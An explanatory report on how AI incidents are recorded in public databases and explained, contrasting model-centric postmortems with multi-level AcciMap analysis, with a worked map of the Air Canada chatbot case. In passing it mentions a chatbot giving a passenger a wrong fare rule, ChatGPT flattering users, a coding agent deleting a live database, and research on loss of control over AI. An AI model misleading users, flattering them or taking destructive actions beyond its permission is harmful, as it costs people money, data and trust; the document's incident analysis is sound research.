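# Explaining AI Incidents at the Regulatory, Organizational and Technical Levels

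## AI incidents, the databases that record them, and two ways of explaining them

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. For example, a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, or a welfare agency's software bills people for debts they do not owe. Public databases list several thousand such events, mostly from press reports. People explain them in two main ways. One is to look for the cause inside the AI system, in its training, code or data. The other, which comes from the study of industrial and transport accidents, is to trace causes beyond the system to the staff who ran it, the managers who approved it and the authorities with a duty to supervise it.

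The 2025 arrest of Hugo Parra in San Diego shows the difference. Police arrested him on felony charges, believing he was the man who had brandished a handgun in the Golden Hill neighbourhood. They had a description of the Alfa Romeo he was riding in, a witness who picked him out in a kerbside line-up, and a "hit" from the city's automatic licence-plate cameras, which the private company Flock runs. According to a lawyer, Alex Coolman, Parra was five miles away at the time. The AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 1811.

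An explanation can start from the system, by examining what the cameras and the matching software did. They may have misread a plate or returned the wrong car, in which case the remedy is a better reader or a stricter threshold for announcing a match. But if the software read the plate correctly and the sighting did not place the car in Golden Hill at the time of the crime, the system worked, and the explanation has to come from the police department. It would cover what officers had learned about how much a hit proves, and whether anyone had to compare the time and place of the sighting with those of the crime. More distant factors include the terms on which the city bought the cameras and any rules the state had made for their use.

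### What counts as an incident

For the editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID), Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system played an important part. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 member countries, has a longer definition. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, describe an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

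- injury or other harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The two definitions differ on near misses, events that could have done harm but did not. Perset and Aranda put these in a separate class, the AI hazard, which covers anything that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. The AIID counts some near misses as incidents, which it calls near harms, provided that something outside the system prevented the harm. It would include a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the editors usually leave the event out because the system's safeguard worked. Under the OECD's wording, both events would be hazards at most. A third collection,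 AIAAIC, defines an incident more loosely, as a sudden event that becomes public and "causes or potentially causes harm" (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*).

AIID editors also consider how large a part the AI played, by asking whether the same harm would probably have happened, in much the same way, without the system. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a hard case. The database had received at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. These reports might fail the test, because one could argue that the harms imposed by the checkpoints' human operators would remain if the software were removed. The test is a sensible way to decide what belongs in a collection of AI incidents, but it examines only one factor, the AI system. An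 investigator can ask the same question about a training course, a budget cut or a missing regulation, and much of the second way of explaining incidents involves asking it.

### Three databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) went public in November 2020 and is run by a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Partnership on AI's launch announcement, *When AI Systems Fail*, says it was modeled on aviation's safety records and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE), which gives publicly disclosed software flaws fixed identifiers. Contributors submit press articles, court filings and official notices. An editor enters each one as a report and attaches it to an existing numbered incident or opens a new one, so a lawsuit two years after the first news story is filed under the same number. The editor also writes a description of about 500 characters and names the developer,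 the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems. The AIID does not determine whether the allegations are true. In early November 2026 the highest incident number on its home page was 1814, which may slightly exceed the real count because editors merge duplicates. In June eDiscovery Today's *The AI Incident Database* (2026) put the number of reports at 6,330, of which 403 concerned "issues", the AIID's term for risks that have not yet produced an event. The editors' interests affect which incidents are added. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents as new between May and July, including a cluster from Kosovo that was added because Atherton decided to work backward through the local press there.

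AIAAIC stands for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open public-interest resource, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. It covers more than the AIID, including other algorithms and automation, and controversies as well as harms. Anyone can propose an entry through an online form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and curators select the entries by hand. They are especially interested in demonstrable harm and in cases where secrecy about a system or its governance contributed to a backlash. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined AIAAIC's records with the AIID's in September 2026 and found 2,872 separate incidents since 2016. Two months later the AIID's numbering had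 reached only 1814, so more than a thousand of these incidents must come from AIAAIC alone.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor selects its entries automatically. A news service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the remaining steps. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. Another model writes the title, summary and harm type from three articles. The monitor gathers articles for only four days after an event, and later ones are likely to appear as separate events. An official finding published a year later will therefore seldom be added to the entry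 for the incident it explains.

At the start of December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards. It applies the term "hazard" broadly. For example, an entry of 1 December concerns a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to launch an AI data centre into orbit. Allmendinger and colleagues screened the monitor's records for actual harm, merged those that duplicated the other two databases, and kept 6,129.

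All three collections depend mainly on what journalists find out. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that news coverage favours sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and diffuse harms. The companies involved reported fewer than 2 percent of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched with US securities filings. Reporters can usually describe the harm and name the product, but it is much harder for them to get the minutes of the meeting that approved the product's release.

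### Explaining an incident by the model

A model-centric postmortem explains an incident by the AI system: the model, its training and data, the prompt, the code, or the tools the system could use. This approach comes from software engineering. When an online service fails, its engineers restore it, reconstruct the timeline from logs, look for the change that broke it, and write up the fixes they plan to make. They tend to find a faulty component, partly because they can repair components. Security practice also focuses on the software. A CVE entry identifies a vulnerability in a particular piece of software so that everyone who runs it can install the same fix, whatever their organization. Machine-learning researchers similarly judge a model by its errors on test questions, and treat each error as a fact about the model that more data or different training might change.

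The AIID has inherited some of this. AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes Goals, Methods, and Failures, a scheme with fields for a system's goal, its technology and its known technical failure. To count as a "variant" of a known incident, a repeat event must involve the same AI system and have similar causes and harms, so incidents at two companies that made the same management mistake with different software would not qualify.

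The approach is popular for good reasons. It is fast because the developer already has the logs and the code. Its claims are also unusually easy to test. An engineer who suspects a recent update can restore the old version, give it the same input and see whether the fault disappears. Few claims about a board of directors or a regulator can be put to a counterfactual test like this. The diagnosis also usually shows what to repair, sometimes for other developers too. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) applies this approach to AI agents, which are systems that act on their own through software tools. It records the mechanism behind each failure, and the records then serve as starting points for test scenarios.

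Model-centric accounts can be sophisticated. Sidhu and colleagues summarize a framework for agent incidents that draws on the study of human error. It covers training data, the tools an agent could reach, malicious instructions hidden in what it read, and mistakes such as misunderstanding a request. These factors all concern the system or its immediate surroundings. A postmortem limited to them can establish that an update was faulty, but not why the company released it or why users' complaints took so long to reach somebody who could withdraw the update.

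### From the broken part to the whole system

Early safety investigators likewise looked for the broken part or the careless operator, and for a simple machine that was often enough. But accidents recurred after owners replaced the part or dismissed the operator, because the tight schedules and confusing controls that had made the error likely were still there. Researchers also found accidents in large plants and transport networks where every component had worked as designed and the harm came from how the components interacted. So investigators widened the inquiry to training, management and regulation. Aviation is the usual success story. AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* cites investigations that cover both technological and human factors, and an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. The figure doesn't show how much of that fall came from investigation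 and how much better aircraft would have achieved anyway.

This wider kind of account, called a multi-level analysis, traces causes through operations, company management, regulators and government, and shows how they connect. The best-known tool for it is the AcciMap, a diagram by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen that links factors on different levels with causal arrows.

Such an analysis needs evidence that a model-centric one does not. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish the technical context of an incident, such as logs of what users and agents did, from the organizational context, which includes design changes after launch, registers of assumed risks, and the routes by which staff approve a decision or escalate a concern. Users' screenshots sometimes reveal a little of the technical context, but the organizational context is recorded in the files of companies and ministries.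 Outsiders see those files only if the owner hands them over or somebody has compulsory powers, the legal right to demand documents, data and testimony. If a public inquiry explains a disaster better than the developer's blog post did, the reason may be a better method or just the power to make people answer, and it is hard to tell which.

### The six cases

Six cases help answer that question. Each has a public record, and they differ in the technology involved, who investigated them and how much outsiders know about them.

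| Case | Technology | Main sources of the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, Tempe, Arizona, 2018 | Self-driving car with a human safety driver | US National Transportation Safety Board, with compulsory powers |
| Cruise robotaxi, San Francisco, 2023 | Driverless taxi | A law firm that the company hired; state and federal regulators |
| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–2019 | Automated calculation of welfare debts | A royal commission, with compulsory powers |
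| ChatGPT's flattery and Claude's infrastructure bugs, 2025 | Chatbots | The developers, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Grok, 2025–2026 | Chatbot on the social network X | Short company statements, journalists, regulators |
| Database deletion, 2025 | Coding agent with access to live data | Public posts by the user and the agent's vendor |

The two car cases make the closest comparison, since the technology is similar and the investigators were very different. Robodebt is a borderline case under the definition because its software did arithmetic and learned nothing from data. It is included because the royal commission could follow decisions up to senior officials and ministers. The developer postmortems, which count as one case, show the model-centric account at its best. Claude's bugs made its answers worse, and Atherton and McGregor would normally exclude degraded performance without serious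 consequences, but the case is included for the detail Anthropic published.

Choosing cases for their detailed records makes the sample unrepresentative. Many database entries rest on a handful of news articles, so a well-documented incident is unusual. Governments also tend to appoint investigators with compulsory powers after deaths and mass injustice, and mostly leave chatbot failures for the developer to investigate. If the Robodebt record explains more than the Grok record does, the method, the investigators' powers and the scale of what went wrong are all possible reasons.

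## How an AcciMap is built

The AcciMap came out of a theory about why companies with engineers, procedures and inspectors still have large accidents. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) recalls that his research group kept having to widen its subject. It started with control systems for hazardous plants, but soon took up psychology because accident records pointed to trouble between operators and their equipment. It went on to management research because managers set the conditions in which operators worked, and finally brought in lawyers because regulation affects how seriously managers take safety. Each discipline explained its own level well, but none described how the levels worked together.

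### Levels, feedback and drift

Rasmussen treated safety as an engineering control problem, like keeping a boiler at the right temperature. The lowest level of his model is a hazardous process, such as a chemical reaction or a ship at sea. The levels above it are, in ascending order, the staff, their managers, the company, the regulators and industry associations, and the government.

Decisions become more detailed as they pass down through these levels. A legislature ranks conflicting goals, such as safety and employment. Regulators turn the law into rules for a type of workplace, the company fits the rules to its own equipment, and managers turn them into plans that staff carry out. Information passes back up through logs, incident reports, operations reviews and accident analyses. Rasmussen stressed the importance of this feedback: "No control system will perform better than its measuring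 channel." For example, if staff stop reporting near misses, managers won't learn that a schedule is causing them and will keep approving it.

The levels also change at different speeds. Technology changes faster than management, and legislation changes slowest. Rasmussen cites an estimate that US regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop an adequate detailed rule.

Work practices can also become more dangerous without anyone choosing to take a risk. Every job leaves people some freedom in how they do it, and Rasmussen pictured that freedom as a space with three boundaries. The company fails financially past the first, the workload becomes unacceptable past the second, and the work becomes unsafe past the third. Managers push away from the first by cutting costs and staff push away from the second by saving effort, so both tend to push towards the third. People constantly try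 small variations in how they work and keep the ones that save money or effort. A safety campaign pushes the other way, but only while it lasts.

Backup safeguards can hide this drift. Skipping one of several protections usually has no visible effect, so nobody notices that the safety margin has shrunk. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added equipment, truck companies had a habit of overloading, and passenger numbers were too high, all of which made the ship less stable. Other managers had moved it to a harbour with a different berth and put the crew under time pressure. Each decision made sense to the people who made it, but none of them could see all the decisions together.

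Rasmussen concluded that removing the final trigger would probably only have delayed such an accident, because some other ordinary variation would have set it off. He drew the pattern from court reports on disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. These reports are weak evidence for a general law, since they leave out companies that drifted just as far without an accident. The pattern is still useful to investigators. People rarely follow rules to the letter, so it is easy to find somebody who broke one after any accident, and investigators learn more by asking why breaking it had become normal.

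### The ten steps

Rasmussen's first AcciMap showed a road tanker that lost control, ruptured and spilled oil into a town's water supply. Rasmussen and Svedung (2000) set out the format more fully in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*. The bottom level shows the accident scene, including the narrow road and a boulder beside it. The level above shows the sequence of events. Higher levels show the decisions that created the conditions for the accident, such as how the haulage company scheduled its trips, how the authorities planned road maintenance, and what the regulations required of tanks.

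They gave only an outline of how to draw one. Wong and Pawlicki (2025), in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, list ten steps from the latest guidelines:

1. Decide the aim and scope of the analysis.
2. Collect the data.
3. Adapt the system levels to the case, adding or renaming some if necessary.
4. Draw the Actor Map, which lists the people and organizations with safety responsibilities at each level.
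5. Map the flow of events up to the outcome.
6. Identify the contributory factors.
7. Place each factor on the level of the actor it concerns.
8. Join the factors with arrows that show cause and effect.
9. Review the diagram and finish it.
10. Have subject-matter experts review it.

The scope set in step 1 can determine the findings. In Wong and Pawlicki's worked example, staff treated a radiotherapy patient 10 cm from the intended spot. The analysis covers only one hospital department, so its map has three levels and cannot include a regulator.

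Step 4 reverses the order Rasmussen and Svedung used. They built a generalized AcciMap from several accidents of one kind, then derived the Actor Map from it. The advantage of drawing the Actor Map first is that it includes actors with no known part in the event, so the analyst has to ask about them.

The ten steps stop before recommendations, although Wong and Pawlicki assume that these should follow. A simpler version by the researcher Kate Branford has nine steps, ending with recommendations, and four levels: external, organizational, immediate events and conditions, and outcomes. In *An evaluation of the formalised AcciMap approach for accident analysis in healthcare*, Igene, Johnson and Long (2021) had 15 safety and risk staff from Scotland's health service try it. After an hour of training, three teams each produced a map in two hours. The participants generally found the method intuitive,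 though some doubted that it was as easy to use as the root cause analysis they already knew.

### What an arrow means

HPOG's *The AcciMap approach*, a guide from the oil and gas industry, defines an arrow from A to B as a claim that B would probably not have occurred without A and that B follows directly from A, with no missing factor in between. Several arrows can lead to or from one box. "Inadequate training" is a better label for a box than "training" because it shows what would have had to be different.

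HPOG also tells analysts to check each factor against the accident itself. This check is easy to skip, but it is necessary for long chains. Suppose each of four arrows in a chain has an 80 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all four are right is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. The link between a government policy at the top and the harm at the bottom can therefore be probably wrong even when each arrow is probably right.

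Missing safeguards are harder to test as causes than events are. To claim that the absence of a regulation contributed, an analyst has to say what the regulation would have required and why the company would have complied. The analyst also has to decide where to stop, since HPOG remarks that any chain of causes could in theory go back to the big bang. Its rule is to follow each chain as far as possible, and at least to the organizational level.

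Rasmussen and Svedung used a looser standard. They wanted to find every decision-maker who could have changed the course of events, including those who had made no mistake, and they put this ahead of "a truthful representation of facts". Their standard suits a workshop on improving a system, because the map identifies people who might prevent the next accident. But it doesn't establish that their decisions caused the last one, so an AcciMap meant to explain an incident needs HPOG's stricter test.

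### A small example: the Air Canada chatbot

The facts of this example come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the date of the ticket. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page where the airline ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought a full-price ticket to Toronto that day and another back to Vancouver five days later, then applied for the reduction. The airline refused. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

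This analysis covers the loss of that money, from the chatbot's answer to the refusal, and uses only the tribunal's decision as data. The table combines the Actor Map with the AcciMap's boxes. Most of the actors on the upper four levels are inferred, since any large Canadian airline would have them or answer to them. The numbers identify the factors.

| System level | Actors | Factors on record | Boxes left empty |
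|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Federal and provincial lawmakers | None | Whether any law dealt with automated advice to customers |
| Regulators and standards bodies | Canadian Transportation Agency; provincial consumer-protection offices | None | Whether anyone supervised what airlines' chatbots told passengers |
| Company management | Executives in charge of fares and of the website | (1) The airline accepts no bereavement claims after travel. (2) It lets a chatbot answer questions about fare rules. | Who approved the chatbot, for what reasons and after what assessment of risk |
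| Technical and operational management | Fare-policy staff; chatbot staff; any outside supplier | (3) The airline does too little to make sure that the chatbot is accurate. | Who wrote or tested the answer; whether other customers had complained |
| People and processes at the time | Moffatt; a telephone agent | (4) Moffatt relies on the answer and buys two full-price tickets. (5) The agent quotes the reduced fare, with no sign of having explained when to claim it. | What else the agent said |
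| Model, equipment and surroundings | None (the chatbot and the website are equipment) | (6) The chatbot gives the wrong rule. (7) The correct rule is on a separate page, behind a link. | What kind of software the chatbot was, and why it gave this answer |

The first arrows run from the airline's use of a chatbot for fare rules (2) and its weak checks (3) to the wrong answer (6). Without the chatbot, Moffatt would have had to read the policy page or ask an employee, and with better checks, somebody would probably have noticed that the answer conflicted with the page. The arrow from the wrong answer to the purchase (4) is the best supported on the map, because the tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full price. The position of the correct rule (7) also has an arrow to the purchase, because a customer who saw both rules together would probably have asked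 which was right. The purchase and the ban on claims after travel (1) together produce the loss. If the airline had accepted late claims, as its chatbot said it did, Moffatt would have got the money back.

The telephone agent (5) gets only a dotted arrow because there is no evidence about whether the agent mentioned the time limit, and Moffatt may never have asked. The call took place on 11 November, so a warning could at least have prevented the purchase of the return ticket.

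Two of these arrows point up, from the bottom level to the people above it. HPOG says every arrow should point down, which works in Branford's version because that version has no separate level for equipment. In Rasmussen's six levels, a chatbot is one level below the customer it misleads, so the arrow between them has to point up.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". This argument doesn't belong on the map, even under company management as a sign of a careless attitude to automation. The airline made it in a lawsuit after the harm, and there is no evidence that anybody there held this view when the chatbot went online.

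The top two levels and much of the third are empty. An empty box can mean that nothing on that level contributed or that nobody looked, and here nobody had reason to look. The Civil Resolution Tribunal had to decide whether Air Canada owed Moffatt money, and a finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care was enough. The tribunal didn't need the airline's files to set the damages either. When Air Canada produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, the tribunal drew an adverse inference, meaning it assumed the missing evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure. An investigator can't use such an inference to find out why the chatbot was wrong.

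The gap at the bottom is more surprising, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. It may have been a fixed script that nobody had updated, or a language model that made up a rule. The record therefore contains too little for a model-centric postmortem, just as it does for a full multi-level analysis.

The map does suggest more remedies than the airline mentioned. An employee told Moffatt in February 2023 that Air Canada had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, which would correct one answer. The remedy for factor 3 is to compare the chatbot's answers regularly with the published rules, and the remedy for factor 1 is to honour claims from customers whom the website has misled. But both factors were already in the decision. Arranging them by level mainly produced a list of questions that an investigator with compulsory powers could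 have made Air Canada answer.

### Three other methods

CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory, would look for the control loop that failed. It builds on STAMP, a model by the American engineer Nancy Leveson in which accidents result from inadequate control, even if no component breaks. As Wong and Pawlicki describe it, the investigator assembles the basic facts, draws the safety control structure, examines each controller, looks for flaws in the structure as a whole, and plans improvements. A controller needs a goal, a means of acting, an accurate picture of the process and feedback about its state. Feedback stands out in the Air Canada case, because Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the wrong answer 12 weeks after receiving it and the decision mentions no earlier report of the fault. A CAST analyst would ask who was supposed to read the chatbot's conversations. The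 method would probably miss the ban on late claims, because the ban was a commercial choice that worked as the airline intended. Still, the choice between CAST and AcciMap may matter less than it seems. Hamim, Hasanat-E-Rabbi and colleagues (2022), in *Taking a mixed-methods approach to collision investigation*, applied both, along with a psychological method, to a fatal collision between a train and a van in Bangladesh, and many of their recommendations came from more than one method. The same team did all the analyses, which may account for some of the overlap.

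HFACS, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, is a checklist that Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for US naval aviation. It sorts causes into unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision and organizational influences. It is based on James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which accidents happen when the holes in several layers of protection line up. In the Air Canada case, the weak checks would count as a supervisory or organizational failure. Fixed categories make it possible to compare hundreds of incidents, which is hard with AcciMaps because each analyst words the boxes differently. Salmon and Hulme recommend a shared classification scheme for AcciMaps too in *The big picture on accident causation*. But the standard HFACS categories don't cover anything outside the organization, so they would leave out the two empty levels at the top of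 the Air Canada map. The wrong answer itself also fits badly, because HFACS starts from an unsafe act by a person.

FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, was developed by the Danish researcher Erik Hollnagel and starts with normal work. The analyst describes each function by its inputs, outputs, preconditions, resources, controls and timing, then asks how ordinary variations in several functions could combine. For Air Canada, the functions would include setting a fare rule, updating the policy page, updating the chatbot and handling claims. If staff usually updated the page on the day a rule changed and the chatbot some weeks later, customers would get conflicting answers after every change, although everyone was working as usual. FRAM is well suited to finding this kind of cause, but it needs a description of everyday work at the airline, and the decision says almost nothing about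 that. The diagram would therefore contain plausible functions and guessed variations, and it would have no level at which to ask about regulators.

### An AcciMap for telecommunications

In *TRAM*, Wienen, Bukhsh and colleagues (2026) describe an AcciMap adapted for telephone and data networks, which they developed with operators. In their first case, an attack that flooded a company's network with traffic, they found no proper place on the map for software and data, so they added a layer for information and communication technology between the organization and the physical events. They also map the technical failures before any human actions, because participants otherwise argued about blame. Where it helps, they split the map into how the failure began and how the company recovered.

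The largest change Wienen and colleagues make to the AcciMap is to include loops. An AcciMap normally runs one way, from causes to effects, but a failure at an operator they call Gamma reinforced itself. A routing component stopped responding while engineers were backing it up. Messages piled up in the server that holds subscribers' details until the server failed, and customers lost 4G. Their phones fell back on older networks and kept trying to reconnect to 4G, which flooded the server with requests and led to a complete outage. Gamma ended the outage by blocking every phone, restarting the server and letting the phones reconnect in small batches. Wienen and colleagues draw this loop on the map and mark the point where Gamma broke it, so the map can also guide the response to the next outage.

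Four workshops on the Gamma outage produced 91 causal factors and 265 recommendations. These large numbers reflect the method, but at least as much the access to Gamma's own technical and communications staff, who supplied the facts. The staff took part voluntarily, and participants did not respond when the company's continuity managers asked them to rank the recommendations. Wienen and colleagues think a sponsor in senior management would have helped.

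### How far these methods have reached AI

Most recent work on AI concerns accidents that have not happened yet. Its main tool is STPA, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which uses the same theory as CAST but starts from a design. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, draw the control structure, identify control actions that would be unsafe, and work out how each could occur. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) turned this method into prompts for finding ways people could lose control of an AI system. They tried the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. Their framework covers a simple control loop in operation, and they leave multi-agent and self-modifying systems for later work.

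Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, went further up the hierarchy. They modelled a generic AI developer that uses coding agents on its own software, and applied STPA, FRAM and a related method, STECA, which checks a planned system for missing controls. Applying STECA to companies' published safety frameworks and existing laws, they found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The public documents named nobody responsible for four important tasks, including incident reporting and the authority to pause or restrict a system. One controller could widen a system's deployment, but no counterpart could narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues note that companies may have filled these posts without telling the public. More disclosure would fill these gaps, as it would the empty boxes on the Air Canada map.

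Retrospective AcciMaps of AI incidents seem to be much rarer, probably partly because they need different evidence. A hazard analysis can begin with published policies and reasonable assumptions, but an AcciMap of a real event requires evidence of what particular people knew and decided. One of the few published examples covers the Uber crash in Tempe, where federal investigators had already collected that evidence.

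## What would show that the analysis explains more, and how reliable it is

A multi-level analysis adds explanatory power only if it explains something that a model-centric account of the same incident leaves open. A longer list of causes isn't necessarily a better explanation, and an AcciMap will nearly always contain more causes than a developer's postmortem because the analyst has six levels to fill. The fair comparison is with the best model-centric account anybody could have written, since almost any analysis explains more than a company statement about a "technical issue".

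### Three tests

Suppose that after a software update, a bank's chatbot gives customers wrong advice about mortgages for six weeks. The model-centric account traces the advice to the update. A multi-level analysis adds two factors: the bank had disbanded the team that read complaints about the chatbot, and its chief executive had promised investors the update by the summer.

The first test is counterfactual. Without each added factor, the incident would probably not have happened, or not in the same form. The closure passes if customers complained in the first week and the old team used to forward such complaints to the engineers within a day or two, because keeping the team would then have prevented most of the six weeks of bad advice. The chief executive's promise passes only if it changed something, for example if somebody cut the testing period to keep it. If the update went through the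 usual tests at the usual pace, the promise should be removed from the map.

The second test is whether the analysis explains why the incident happened here and not elsewhere. Suppose another bank uses the same model and installed the same update, but withdrew it after two days. The update can't explain the difference, because both banks had it. The loss of the complaints team can explain it, if the other bank kept its own. A factor that is present everywhere, such as the lack of a law on chatbots, can pass the first test but fail this one. It still matters to lawmakers, because it may raise the number of incidents across a whole industry. Good comparisons are hard to find, since investigators rarely visit companies where nothing went wrong. An earlier release at the same company is often the best substitute.

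The third test is whether the analysis leads to preventive measures that the model-centric account does not. The bank's engineers would withdraw the update and add mortgage questions to their tests. The multi-level analysis leads to giving somebody the job of reading complaints every day and the authority to withdraw an update, which would also help with faults nobody has thought of yet. A measure counts only if a particular person or organization could carry it out. If the engineers had already recommended better monitoring of complaints, the same recommendation would not count in favor of the multi-level analysis.

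### Method and evidence

An analysis can pass all three tests and still be a poor argument for AcciMaps, because the gain may come from the evidence rather than the method. A parliamentary inquiry that obtains emails showing that the bank's managers closed the complaints team will explain more than the bank's blog post about the update. But an engineer with the same emails might notice the closure without drawing a diagram.

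Cleaner comparisons are possible in principle. To measure what the method adds, researchers could give two people the same documents and ask one to write a model-centric account and the other to draw an AcciMap. To measure what the evidence adds, they could ask one person to draw a map from public sources and redraw it after reading the emails. Real incidents seldom allow either comparison, but the record often shows where each added factor came from. If the closure was already public knowledge and earlier accounts had ignored it, its inclusion is due to the method. If the bank released the emails only under legal compulsion, what they added is due mostly to the investigator's powers. The method may still have helped, because an investigator who sees an empty box at the management level of the map is more likely to demand the emails.

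A developer can read its own files without compulsory powers, so if its postmortem stops at the faulty update, it probably had the evidence to go further. Its engineers may never have looked for organizational or regulatory causes, or the company may have looked and preferred not to publish something that could help people sue it.

The workshop that Igene and colleagues held for Scottish health staff shows how the method can be applied when evidence is missing. The three teams analysed a case from an American hospital, where staff took the wrong patient for an invasive heart procedure because her name resembled another patient's. They had a timeline of the morning's events but none of the original analysis. All three noticed that the heart laboratory's computer did not exchange data with the hospital's main system. But the timeline contained nothing about regulators or government, so the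 teams filled that level with different guesses. One team suggested inconsistent e-health technology and the legal implications of consent. Another suggested budget cuts and government targets for waiting lists, and the third suggested waiting times and the demographics of demand. Waiting-time targets are a familiar pressure in Britain's National Health Service, so the staff had probably attributed a problem from their own workplace to the American hospital. The maps do use broken outlines to mark these factors as inferences.

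### Objections to looking higher

The most obvious objection, which the workshop also illustrates, is that anybody who looks for causes at higher levels will find them. Every company has a limited budget and every government has left something unregulated, so an analyst can fill in the upper levels of a map for any incident, even one that came from a single coding mistake. This is a good reason to apply the first two tests strictly. A shortage of inspectors is a cause only if an extra inspector would probably have examined this product and could have stopped it. It also helps to look at an analyst's other maps, because somebody who finds a failure of government in all 20 incidents they analyse would probably find one in any incident.

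A related problem is that analysts have no agreed stopping rule. HPOG advises following each chain as far as possible, but with the same documents, one analyst could stop at a manager and another at a minister. No single rule suits everyone, because a company that wants to improve its own procedures has little use for a chain that ends in parliament. But analysts can state their rule before they start. A reasonable rule for AI incidents is to end each chain at the last factor that some person or organization could have changed and that is supported by evidence specific to the incident. "Competition between AI companies" would then stay off the map unless, for example, the minutes of a meeting show that managers brought a release forward because of a rival. Model-centric accounts also have a stopping rule, which is to end at the system, usually without a stated reason.

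Hindsight is harder to deal with, because an investigator who knows the outcome can pick one worried email out of thousands and wonder how anybody missed it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people often did see disasters coming. They say the hazards behind accidents such as Bhopal and the space shuttle Challenger were well known beforehand, but organizations failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the shuttle's rubber seals could fail, but that knowledge was scattered across many teams.

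Evidence that there were warnings is not enough to judge whether ignoring them was unreasonable. An investigator would also need the files on equally serious warnings that came to nothing, to see how many there were, and has to judge each decision by what the person knew at the time.

In one of Kroll and colleagues' AI examples, a US healthcare model used the cost of patients' past care as a measure of how ill they were. The model underestimated Black patients' needs because their care had cost less than that of white patients with equivalent conditions. The developers were explicitly concerned about bias but didn't see that their choice of measure concealed it. An analyst can fairly put that choice on the map as a cause, but it would be hindsight to call it an ignored warning.

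Another worry is that a map with a dozen organizations on it spreads the blame so thinly that nobody has to answer for the harm. Rasmussen and Svedung also include people who made no mistake, which is little comfort to the victims. How thinly the blame is spread depends a lot on the labels. "Weak oversight" identifies nobody, while "the head of product approved the release without seeing the test results" identifies one person and one decision. Kroll and colleagues want organizations to keep responsibilities traceable, which would make such specific labels possible. They also argue that technical approaches to AI safety already shift responsibility onto front-line developers and users. That seems right, but the worry has some force when the company under scrutiny draws the map, because it would benefit from putting many organizations at the government level.

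The last objection is that the higher factors are too general to act on. The Scottish teams wrote "management complacency" and "lack of safety culture", and it's hard to know what a hospital should do about either. There is some evidence that AcciMaps encourage such general findings. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared published analyses of the 2014 sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. The recommendations from AcciMaps tended to concern the system as a whole, while those from STAMP, the theory behind CAST, covered a wider range across several levels. The third test would remove the vaguest factors from the count, though an analyst can often make one specific enough to keep by asking what people did. For instance, the team that wrote "management complacency" had discussed a more useful idea, that managers let staff make decisions alone as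 long as nothing went wrong.

### Whether two analysts find the same causes

All of this assumes that the map depends mainly on the incident and not on who drew it. Researchers have tested this assumption by measuring reliability and validity. Reliability is consistency between analysts, or between one analyst's first and second attempts. Validity, in most of these studies, means agreement with a map drawn by experts, which is a weaker standard than it sounds because nobody has the true list of causes.

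Branford, whose nine-step version of the method the Scottish teams used, had several people analyse the same accident independently. Their results had similarities, but each participant's differed from the experts' and from every other participant's. Some differences were only in wording, and better instructions could have prevented others. But some changed the meaning of the analysis and were arguably unavoidable, because parts of the method require judgement.

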